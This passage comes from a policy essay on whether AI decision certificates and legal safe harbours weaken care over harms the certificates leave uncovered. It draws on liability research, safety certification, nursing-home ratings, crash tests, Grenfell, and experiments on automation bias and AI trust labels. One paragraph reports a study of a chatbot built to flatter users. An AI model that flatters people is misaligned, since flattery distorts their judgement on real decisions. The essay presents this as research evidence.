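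Congress included the defence for employers who checked documents because legislators worried that employers who feared punishment for an honest mistake would turn away anyone who looked or sounded foreign. Calavita argues that the defence also served to win over business groups, and the US Chamber of Commerce did go from opposing the law to endorsing it. A similar concern about overcaution could arise with AI certificates. A bank that feared liability for every mistaken payment might block transfers by whole groups of customers, and a narrow defence could discourage this without excusing payments the bank knew were fraudulent.

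This analogy is closer than the one with encryption in one respect, because the employer completed a separate record for each decision. The main difference is that the employer had weaker evidence, since it only looked at papers the worker supplied, while Salfeld-Nebgen's hub gets signed facts from independent sources. A hospital would find it harder to obtain a false certificate than these employers found it to accept a false document. But like them, it could still know something important that the record did not require it to mention.

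### How much care liability produces

A safe harbour can reduce care by weakening the threat of lawsuits only if that threat was already making people more careful. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) examined earlier reviews of research on whether the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm, covering medical malpractice, car accidents, company directors, defective products, pollution and injuries at work. In every area but one, it found no conclusive evidence either way.

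Most of the studies examined what happened after a legislature reduced liability, which in medicine often meant capping damages. Of eight studies of caps on damages for losses such as pain and suffering, six found no link with the quality of care. One of the others found that caps were associated with fewer deaths among patients aged 45 to 65, the opposite of what we would expect if liability deterred careless treatment. Studies of car accidents compared places before and after the adoption of *no-fault* insurance, under which a victim's insurer pays and the careless driver is no longer liable. Six found that fatal accidents rose by 2% to 15%, and five found no effect.

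One reason for such weak results may be that few victims sue. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite research in which only 2–3% of patients injured by medical negligence filed a claim, and only half of those who claimed received money. The Harvard study of New York hospitals found a much higher filing rate, one in 7.5. On van Rooij and Brownlee's figures, a hospital whose carelessness caused $1 million of harm would expect to pay between $10,000 and $15,000, assuming that successful patients recovered their full losses. A safe harbour couldn't reduce *b* by much more than that.

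However, these studies are a poor guide to a blanket safe harbour. A cap leaves patients free to sue and reduces only part of the award, so *b* may have changed too little for researchers to detect an effect. Drivers also have other reasons to avoid accidents, such as the risk of being hurt themselves, whereas a bank using an AI agent doesn't share its customers' risk. Van Rooij and Brownlee conclude only that nobody knows whether liability deters in these areas.

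The exception is the liability of company directors to shareholders. Seven studies found that firms whose directors were insured against shareholder lawsuits behaved in riskier ways. For example, they were more likely to overpay when buying other firms and to have to correct their published earnings. This evidence concerns decisions made inside organisations, so it may be more relevant to deployers than research on drivers is. But directors who know trouble is coming have more reason to buy insurance, so the link probably exists partly because risk leads firms to insure. Baker and Griffith also concluded from interviews with people in the industry that insurers did not monitor the companies whose directors they covered, which casts doubt on the hope that insurers will enforce care.

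The cleanest test of removing liability altogether comes from the US military. Active-duty service members can't sue over negligent treatment by military doctors at a military hospital. Family members and retired personnel can sue over treatment at the same hospital, and everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian one. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how doctors behave when a patient can't sue.

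NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains how the study estimated the effect of immunity. The study measured the difference in treatment between military and civilian hospitals for active-duty patients, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. Simply comparing soldiers with their relatives would mislead because soldiers may need different treatment, and simply comparing military with civilian hospitals would also mislead.

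Frakes and Gruber also studied the closure of military hospitals between 2003 and 2013, which moved some active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Their online appendix lists 15 closures. A closure made patients living nearby about 23% less likely to receive inpatient care in any military hospital. Afterwards, the intensity of treatment for active-duty patients rose by about 3–4% relative to other patients in the same areas. Most of these active-duty patients did not move to civilian hospitals, so the effect on those who did must have been larger.

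Immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5% and diagnostic tests by 22%. Deaths, readmissions and similar outcomes showed no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber describe their evidence on spending as suggestive, and NBER reports that the findings on outcomes are inconclusive.

The fall in testing shows that *b* was high enough to influence these doctors, even though few injured patients sue. Doctors may overestimate the risk, or they may dread a lawsuit for reasons other than money. In research that van Rooij and Brownlee cite, doctors in Texas feared liability more than doctors in Denmark did and practised more defensive medicine, but knew less about the law, which suggests that they misjudged the risk. If deployers also overestimate their liability, a safe harbour could reduce care by more than the change in their actual legal risk would justify.

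The findings on outcomes support those who want to protect deployers. If doctors can drop a fifth of their tests without patients suffering, much of the care that liability produces has little value. This fits Abraham and colleagues' complaint about defensive medicine. A hospital that spent less on care after getting a certificate might then be cutting only precautions that had protected it from lawsuits.

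But only 0.47% of patients in the study died within 90 days of admission, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. A 10% increase in that rate would mean about one more death per 2,100 admissions. Doctors' immunity when treating soldiers also differed from protection tied to a certificate, because it covered every kind of treatment and doctors did nothing to earn it. In the model, it removed the legal part of both *a* and *b*. A certificate with a blanket shield would lower only *b*, so care over uncovered harm could fall further than it did in this study if the two kinds of care are substitutes.

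The patients were also unusual, since people on active duty tend to be healthier than the general population and few are likely to have the failing kidneys that make a standard dose dangerous.

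## Evidence from certified organisations and narrow tests

The hospitals, lenders and employers in those studies gained some protection by passing a check, so it is hard to tell whether the protection or the check itself changed their behaviour. Many other certificates and scores improve an organisation's reputation but barely improve its legal position, so they are better evidence on the effort channel. They help show whether the two kinds of care in the two-task model are substitutes (*k* is positive) or complements (*k* is negative).

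### A certificate for workplace safety

The best evidence of improvement concerns OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace health and safety that took effect in 1999 and has since been replaced by ISO 45001. To earn a certificate, a workplace must show an outside auditor that it has certain procedures, such as assessing risks, involving workers and having senior managers review the results. Injuries are an uncovered harm because the auditor certifies that these procedures exist, not that few people get hurt.

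Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries. The workplaces that sought certificates were already safer than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's benefit. They therefore paired certified workplaces with uncertified ones that, judging by their recorded characteristics, had been about as likely to seek a certificate, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. If, for example, injuries fell from 100 to 72 at the certified workplaces and from 100 to 90 at their matches, the researchers would estimate that injuries at the certified workplaces would have fallen to 90 anyway. They would attribute only the further drop from 90 to 72, which is 20%, to certification.

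These numbers are invented, except for the 20%, which is the reduction in injury and illness cases that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

The method can't rule out every other explanation. A company might hire a keener safety manager who applies for the certificate and also prevents injuries. Certified employers might also become more reluctant to record injuries. That reluctance would probably reduce recorded minor injuries most, since they are the easiest to hide, but BSI's *Prioritizing people* reports reductions of similar size for cases of different severity. BSI sells certification, and its claim that the research "conclusively" proves the benefit is too strong for a study of roughly 300 certified workplaces.

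The certificate probably left most of *b* intact, because an injured American worker can normally claim compensation whatever certificate the employer holds. Some employers may have hoped for more protection. In BSI's report, the lawyer Michael Tooma calls a working safety management system a defence to any prosecution, and such an assurance could lead a client to overestimate its protection.

### Paperwork without prevention

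Certified workplaces can improve on average even if some do little beyond the paperwork. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) looked for such workplaces in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, using a survey of 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces. They scored each workplace out of 100 on procedures, such as assigning responsibility for safety, and on practical prevention, such as instructing workers and reducing physical risks. After adjusting for industry and size, certified workplaces scored 9.3 points higher on procedures and 7.3 points higher on prevention.

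The table divides the workplaces into strong and weak. A workplace counts as weak if its score would put it in the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Strong procedures, strong prevention | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Strong procedures, weak prevention | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| Weak procedures, strong prevention | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Weak procedures, weak prevention | 6.5% | 24.7% |

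Madsen and colleagues suspect window-dressing in some of the certified workplaces in the second row, but such workplaces were just as common in the uncertified group. Among workplaces with strong procedures, 18% of the certified ones had weak prevention, compared with 25% of the others. A certificate therefore didn't indicate empty paperwork, but a customer who saw one couldn't tell which kind of workplace had earned it.

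In the survey, certified workplaces also scored higher on dealing with stress, bullying and threats at work, for example 65.3 against 58.5 on efforts to reduce conflict and bullying. Critics had warned that auditors know little about these dangers and that certified workplaces might neglect them in favour of physical hazards. Certified workplaces scored higher even though their certificate gave them a small safe harbour, by exempting them from a visit by the Danish labour inspectorate.

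This looks like evidence that the two kinds of care are complements, but it is weaker than the American evidence because the workplaces rated themselves and the survey took place only once. If careful employers are more likely to seek certification, as Viswanathan and colleagues found in the United States, the certified group would have scored higher even if the certificate had no effect.

### Why a Spanish survey found little benefit

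Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found a less favourable result in a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at uncertified firms. After adjusting for sector and size, they found that certification was weakly linked to fewer minor accidents and not significantly linked to serious ones. Fatal accidents were more common at certified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05 at uncertified firms.

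The figure for deaths is fragile because it appears to be an average of each firm's own rate. One death at a firm with five employees is a rate of 200 per 1,000, which would raise the average for all 1,898 certified firms by about 0.1.

Selection may explain much of the rest, because in Spain it seems to have worked in the opposite direction. Across 51 branches of the economy, certification was more common where minor and serious accidents were more common (correlations of about 0.6), and construction and metalworking had unusually high shares of certified firms. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues adjusted for only a few broad sectors in their main analysis, so certification could have prevented accidents in a dangerous trade and still looked useless when certified firms there were compared with safer firms elsewhere in the same sector. They also had no data from before the firms became certified.

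The share of firms counted as certified, 37% of the sample, also seems too high. The sample represented 1.1 million Spanish firms, so even if nearly all the certified ones were large, that share implies tens of thousands of certificates in Spain, when there were only about 56,000 worldwide in 2009. Some managers may have been thinking of a different safety certificate, or of none, and counting their firms as certified would make any real difference between certified and uncertified firms harder to detect.

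Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that many firms adopt the standard to look legitimate, which is called symbolic compliance. Their data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the standard were useful and attracted firms with dangerous work. The American study deserves more weight because it followed similar workplaces over time. It supports the view that certification can reduce harms that were not themselves certified, though the size of the reduction is quite uncertain.

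The analogy with a decision certificate is distant, because the standard's auditors examine how a whole organisation looks for danger.

### Nursing homes and unreported care

American nursing homes provide a closer test of the two-task model, because the checked and unchecked parts of the same job can be measured separately. In April 2002, the federal government began publishing scores for every home in six pilot states, and later nationwide. The scores covered only some aspects of care, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities.

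Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the reported aspects of care then improved while the unreported ones got worse. Demand from residents and their families also began to respond to changes in the published scores, which raised the reward for doing well on them (*a* in the model). Lu found no evidence that the homes cut spending on quality. They behaved like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who works the same hours but moves them to the part of the job that pays.

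Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, explains how such a comparison works. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of each home, whether or not the public scores cover them, and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Because the pilot states started early, Lu could compare their homes with homes elsewhere between January and September 2002, on both the reported and the less reported aspects.

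Nonprofit homes shifted their effort as much as for-profit homes did. The nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to get worse on what the scores left out. This counts against the hope that managers in organisations with a mission will address harms that a certificate doesn't cover because they want to do the job well.

Lu cautions that the shift may not have made residents worse off overall. Moving scarce nursing time to the areas covered by the published scores could have been sensible if those areas mattered most to residents' health.

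Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, studied the same policy but found that unreported care improved overall. The gains were largest at homes that scored well on the reported measures or improved on them, while at low-scoring homes unreported care stayed the same or got worse. If both findings are right, *k* probably differs between homes. A well-run home might respond to the scores by training its staff better, which improves all their work, while a struggling one might only be able to move a nurse from one task to another. Lu's comparison also covers only the first few months, when homes had time to reassign staff but perhaps not to improve their management.

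The government later broadened what it published about nursing homes. In *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, Lu (2023) told a Senate committee that the five-star ratings the government introduced in 2008 rely heavily on inspectors' citations. Using citations brings far more aspects of care into the score, but a nursing home can make its care look better than usual when an inspector visits.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records to test whether homes do this. Around an inspection, homes brought in more staff of every main type. On the peak day, nurses worked about 10 more hours in total than usual, and the home admitted 9% fewer new residents. Nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. A home's measured quality was therefore higher than the quality of care its residents got in an ordinary week.

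The ratings were still informative. Chen and Dillender used how much closer each patient lived to a high-rated home than to a low-rated one to keep sicker patients' choice of home from distorting the comparison. Distance influences where people go but shouldn't affect how ill they are. They estimate that a stay in a high-rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. So a check that organisations prepare for can still separate better ones from worse ones, even if it exaggerates how good they all are.

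Chen and Dillender also followed homes after inspectors had cited them for 14 kinds of failing. Some cited failings improved and stayed better, though citations did little where the criteria were vague and the fines small. They found limited evidence that citations affected aspects of care the inspector had not cited. On this evidence *k* is close to zero, between the results of Lu and of Werner and colleagues.

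Unlike decision certificates, nursing-home scores have no pass mark, so a home always gains by scoring higher. A hospital with pass-or-fail certificates should therefore have less reason to move effort out of dose review.

### Cars built for one corner

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, introduced a demanding crash test in 2012. In the test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side, so the impact bypasses the main structure that absorbs a head-on crash. Carmakers changed the structure of 97 models in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

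In 2016 the Institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good for the driver. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for the passenger. Three of the others would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened.

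The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue visibly had different structures on the two sides. Two other models looked symmetrical but also let the barrier in substantially further on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably strengthened the driver's side with a different or slightly thicker material, a difference nobody could see. Buyers could learn that the rating covered only the driver's side only if they read how IIHS ran the test.

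These results do not show that passengers became less safe. IIHS had no matching tests from before 2012, so protection on the passenger's side may have stayed the same while the driver's side improved. Some of the difference is unavoidable because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, because many cars carry only a driver.

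In the older moderate overlap test, 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. IIHS ran this test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well, even the asymmetrical RAV4. Countries that drive on the left run the same test on the American passenger's side, so a carmaker that sells one design worldwide has to protect both sides. By contrast, IIHS was the only organisation running the small overlap test, and it tested only one side.

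Carmakers began to respond before IIHS introduced its passenger rating, which it announced in 2016 that it was considering. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that by October 2017, many of the mid-size cars IIHS tested had better passenger airbags, apparently designed to do well in this test and another. In a later round of tests, five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The rise from one in seven is only a rough guide because the models were not the same.

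Like a decision certificate, a crash rating is exact, reliable and narrow. The main difference is that a crash rating covers a product design, which the manufacturer fixes once, whereas a deployer can change how much care it takes from week to week.

### Harassment procedures that also protect the employer

Companies could rarely use a crash rating or a nursing-home score to defeat a claim. The Supreme Court's 1998 rulings, however, let companies use harassment training and grievance procedures to protect themselves from some claims (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020).

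In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) examined whether such measures reduce harassment. Few victims report it, so counting complaints would be misleading. Dobbin and Kalev reasoned that harassment makes women quit, so an effective measure should be followed by a rise in the share of managers who are women. According to the Harvard Gazette (2019), they followed 805 companies from 1971 to 2002, using surveys of their programmes and the annual workforce figures that employers file with the government.

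After companies introduced grievance procedures, the share of women in management fell. Surveys suggest this is because people who complain often suffer retaliation. Training for all employees, which Dobbin and Kalev say treats them as suspects, could also backfire. Training for managers treated them as allies of the victims and taught them how to intervene, and the share of women in management then rose.

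The two-task model cannot explain the first of these results, because it assumes that care over a certified constraint does some good and that the danger comes from what this care displaces. In that result, the procedure itself may have hurt the people it was supposed to help. A certificate showing that a landlord offered every rejected tenant a human review would have a similar weakness, because it would not show how the landlord treated those who asked for one.

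This is weak evidence on whether legal protection makes companies careless. Most of the 32 years came before the Supreme Court's rulings, so the findings mainly concern the procedures' effects, whatever the company's reason for having them. The share of women managers is also an indirect measure that depends on much besides harassment. The findings do show a danger in attaching legal protection to a procedure before anyone has tested it, because a company could then defend itself in court by citing a grievance procedure that had been driving women out.

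### Product certificates at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding was made of Reynobond 55 PE, an aluminium panel with a plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, describes how a certificate helped lead to the panels being used. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier of building products, issued the certificate in January 2008. In April 2014 the manufacturer, Arconic, gave a copy to the cladding contractor, Harley, specifically to support using the panels on the tower. The Inquiry found that Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architects.

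Part of the problem was that the certificate was defective. Arconic had commissioned fire tests in which the cladding performed poorly, and deliberately concealed the extent of the danger from the BBA. According to the summary of the findings in ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*, Arconic thereby caused the BBA to make statements that Arconic knew were false and misleading. A vendor that supplied the safety data for its own prescribing system could mislead a certifier in the same way.

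The certificate was also narrow. It applied to the panels only after a fabricator had cut and shaped them, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry saw no British or European fire test of the material as it left the factory. More importantly, the building regulations required the external walls to resist the spread of fire, and a wall contains insulation and gaps as well as panels. Even a truthful certificate for the panels could not have established that the finished wall was safe, so someone still had to assess the wall.

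The Inquiry found that people who were supposed to make such assessments relied heavily on certificates. One passage about LABC, which represents council building-control teams, is reproduced on the forum Hereford Voice. It describes two checks that added little to what the certificate said. A council officer agreed to carry out an assessment partly because he knew there would be a second check, but the man responsible for second checks told the Inquiry that he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA certificate. The officer understood that LABC relied on these certificates completely and expected councils to do the same, and the Inquiry thought the evidence supported him.

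One disaster can't show how often this happens, and nobody knows how thoroughly these people would have checked without a certificate. The case is still a close analogy in one respect, because several organisations passed along a document about one component as a reason to trust the whole. A hospital, its software vendor and its insurer could do the same with a certificate for a prescription.

### When improvement spread beyond the check

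Workplace safety improved in ways that no auditor had certified, while passengers in most of the SUVs got less protection than drivers. One reason is that the two checks required different things. An OHSAS auditor checks whether an employer looks for hazards, and an employer that looks may find some that no auditor had in mind. A carmaker could pass the small overlap test by strengthening one front corner of the car, without learning anything about the other. The five prescribing rules are more like the crash test than the audit.

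It also matters whether one improvement can serve both purposes. A symmetrical car body protects both people in the front, and a hospital's link to patients' records can likewise serve both purposes. Staff time has to be divided, because a nurse can't spend the same hour on two residents, and the same limit applies to a hospital's pharmacists.

Other checks and penalties helped too. Carmakers protected passengers in the moderate overlap test because foreign testers tested that side of the car, and employers with a safety certificate still faced claims from injured workers. At Grenfell, however, the later checks that should have caught a dangerous wall relied on the same kind of document as the earlier ones, so they gave little independent protection.

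The findings may differ partly because researchers measured the results differently. Viswanathan and colleagues counted all injuries together, so a 20% fall in the total could hide a rise in injuries from dangers that auditors overlook. Lu and IIHS measured the unchecked part on its own, which is where neglect would show up. The Danish figures on bullying are the only ones here that do this for safety certificates. They are encouraging but can't establish cause and effect.

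The carmakers' response in 2017 suggests one inexpensive way to protect the parts of care that a certificate doesn't cover. They improved passenger airbags partly because IIHS announced that it might test them. If a health agency told certified hospitals that it would examine a random sample of their doses next year, without saying which patients or drugs it would choose, the hospitals would have a reason to start reviewing doses now.

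## Does a certificate make people less attentive?

A hospital that pays for dose review can still miss dangerous doses if its pharmacists stop looking closely at prescriptions that have passed a check. This is the attention channel, and it could work in several ways. People who have done something good may feel free to do less afterwards. People who see that an organisation has a fairness procedure may assume that its decisions are fair. People who work with a reliable machine may stop checking it.

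### Good deeds as a licence

Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for the idea that doing something good makes people feel freer to behave badly later. In a 2001 study, Monin and Miller found that people who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man. Xiao and colleagues repeated the research in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed and quotes its conclusion: "We found no support for a consistent moral credential effect".

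Estimates of the average effect have shrunk too. It was first estimated at 0.31 standard deviations across 91 studies. Later corrections for journals' preference for positive results put it at 0.18 by one method and about zero by another.

Moral licensing may depend on having an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.51 standard deviations when someone observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. In the unobserved experiments, the data were about nine times more likely if licensing did not occur than if it did. This could explain why many online replications failed. But the observed and unobserved experiments may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that an audience causes licensing.

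Deployers obtain certificates partly to show them to others, so the finding about observation is a reason not to dismiss licensing altogether. The analogy is still weak, because a program checks the prescription and the pharmacist has done nothing that would feel like a good deed. Licensing is more plausible among the executives who paid for the certificates and announced them, but these experiments tested individuals, not how companies set budgets.

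In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied a similar effect in advisers with a conflict of interest. Advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some earned more if the estimates were high. Disclosing this conflict could make their advice more biased, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discounting they expect, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate once the listener has been warned.

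A certificate that states its limits is also a disclosure. A vendor might feel that the words "dose not checked" make the hospital responsible for the dose, and then do less to make its system's doses safe. However, the advisers profited directly from misleading people, while a vendor's only gain from a wrong dose is the money it saves on prevention.

Later experiments disagree about disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms may reduce the harm, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete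 for clients.

### Procedures that make decisions look fair

The evidence is stronger that a visible procedure changes how people judge an organisation. In *Presumed Fair*, Kaiser, Major and colleagues report six experiments on promotion, hiring and pay. They found that white people and men thought a company treated minorities and women more fairly if it had a diversity policy, diversity training or a diversity award, even when it was clear that the company had unfairly disadvantaged those groups. Participants also became less sensitive to discrimination.

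People in the disadvantaged group can make the same mistake. In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues had women judge a company whose hiring had disadvantaged women. If the company offered diversity training, the women thought it treated women more fairly and were less supportive of a sexism lawsuit against it. In *Insidious procedures*, Kirby, Kaiser and Major (2015) compared companies that had won a diversity award with companies that had won an unrelated one. They concluded that diversity awards make unfair personnel procedures look legitimate, an effect that isn't just due to winning a prize.

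Kaiser and Major worked on all of these studies, so replications by other teams would make the findings more convincing. The participants also had no responsibility for the companies they judged, whereas a bank's compliance officer has records to consult and a job to protect.

This analogy is closest for certificates in hiring, housing and lending. A judge might take a certificate that a system ignored race as proof that it was fair, and a bank's compliance officer might do the same and dismiss a complaint about postcodes. If applicants also presume the system is fair and don't complain, *b* falls, so the attention channel can contribute to the liability channel.

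In the university press release *Diversity programs give illusion of corporate fairness, study shows* (2013), Kaiser advised companies to examine their own outcome data rather than assume that a programme works because it exists. The bank could likewise compare rejection rates across groups.

### Trusting a machine that reports no problem

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of error, following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A pharmacist who misses a dangerous dose on a certified prescription makes the second kind.

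The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels an AI system suggested for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Reviewing a dose also takes effort, because the pharmacist has to find the kidney results and work out a new dose.

The size of the bias varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. People switched from their own answer to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment measured how often people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked problems the AI had failed to mention.

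Experts doing familiar work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their own work, and the few studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. A pharmacist reviewing real prescriptions has more in common with these experts than with the crowd workers.

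But pharmacists work with the same system for months. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* describes the long-known problem that operators monitor an automated system less actively as it becomes more reliable, and may then become worse at noticing its failures. A short experiment could easily miss this.

Checking less is sometimes sensible. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a dangerous dose, and the certificate check stops 50 prescriptions for other reasons. If dose errors are unrelated to the five rules, about 19 of the 950 that pass will have a dangerous dose. That is still 2%, so a pass is no reason to look less closely. If incomplete records cause both dose errors and rule failures, the check might stop 10 of the 20, leaving 10 among the 950, or about 1%. The pharmacist could then reasonably spend a little less time on certified prescriptions. A hospital can find out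 which case applies by reviewing a random sample of prescriptions that passed.

Reduced attention could explain both the careless handling of encrypted laptops that Miller and Tucker suspected and the reliance on a certificate at Grenfell, but neither case is firm evidence of it.

### Experiments with AI labels

The closest published experiment concerns investment advice. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people online to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: an AI with no label, an AI with a certificate from the German testing organisation TÜV, an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human.

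| | AI, no label | AI, certified | AI, formally verified | Human, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average sum invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median sum invested | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Among the AI advisers, the labels had no significant effect on trust or the sum invested. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median for the verified system, but their test on the ranking of the investments found no significant difference (p = 0.42). Because the money was imaginary, participants had little reason to study the labels.

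The labels did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. Tausch and colleagues see this as a benefit, but they didn't test whether people's understanding was correct. A pharmacist who wrongly believes they understand a certified system might see less need to check its doses.

Other experiments have found that labels do raise trust. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) described fictional AI systems to participants, some with a "trustworthy AI" label. The first two experiments used a system that screens job applicants and recruited 128 and 232 people, mainly through social media. The label raised people's intention to use the system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first and by more than 2 points in the second. In the third experiment, which had 846 participants and the most representative sample, it raised intention by about half a point.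 The effect did not differ significantly between high-stakes uses, such as job applications, and low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations.

Even the half-point figure may exaggerate what a label adds. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that the unlabelled systems had "not received a certification label", which could have suggested that they had failed a test. The experiments also measured only trust and intentions, so they can't show whether anyone would have overlooked an error.

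An experiment with 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations comes closer to measuring attention. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's second-hand summary of the research, reports that before people used the system, certification raised their average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered their vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Both effects faded once people had used the system, and its actual reliability then mattered most. The drop in vigilance came before people had any output to check, so it reflects their attitude rather than errors they missed.

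Certification had one benefit in this experiment: people followed an unreliable system's correct advice more often if the system was certified. OwnYourAI does not report whether they also accepted more of its wrong advice, which matters more for uncovered harm.

### Telling people what the label leaves out

None of these label experiments shows whether stating a certificate's limits would be an effective remedy. Tausch and colleagues told people that TÜV's certificate did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, and that the mathematical proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. But they had no label without such a statement for comparison. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, but not what those criteria left out. This difference might explain why only their labels raised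 trust, but so might many other differences between the studies.

People may recognise some limits of certificates without help. Interviews for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023) suggested that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a model's performance are harder to address.

Warning people about an AI system's weaknesses had a small effect in a study that did not involve certificates. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. The researchers gave one group an extra warning, with examples, that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. They then measured how closely people's trust matched the system's actual performance. For judgements of individual cases, the set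 of images people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in this match, while what the researchers had told them beforehand explained only about another 3%. The match did not improve as people worked through the images.

A warning can also change what people think of a system without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people accepted the chatbot's advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) found that people's reported trust in a system is distinct from their reliance on it, and recommends measuring the two separately. A pharmacist could therefore read "dose not checked" on a certificate, rate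 it as less trustworthy, and still approve the dose.

These warnings described general flaws. "Dose not checked" might work better because it names a specific task still to be done, especially if the screen also shows the kidney results.

### Could certificates free people to look elsewhere?

A certificate could also improve attention. If a program reliably checks interactions, licences and ages, the pharmacist can spend that time on the dose instead. In the two-task model, care over uncovered harm (*y*) equals *b* − *kx*, where *x* is care over the certified constraints, which so far has taken effort from the deployer. If the program takes over that work completely, staff effort on *x* falls to zero and *y* equals *b*. With *b* at 1 and the two kinds of care as substitutes (*k* = 0.5), *y* rises from 0.67 to 1.

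The result reverses if the two kinds of care are complements. With *k* at −0.5, *y* falls from 2 to 1. This could happen if a pharmacist who checks interactions by hand has to open the patient's record and notices the kidney results there. Once a program does the checking, the pharmacist may have no reason to open the record.

The benefit also depends on how the hospital uses the time it saves. Suppose a pharmacist has five minutes for each prescription and spends three on routine checks and two on reviewing the dose. If the hospital still allows five minutes after the program takes over the routine checks, the pharmacist can spend all five reviewing the dose. If the hospital expects a prescription every minute instead, even an attentive pharmacist has only half as long to review the dose as before.

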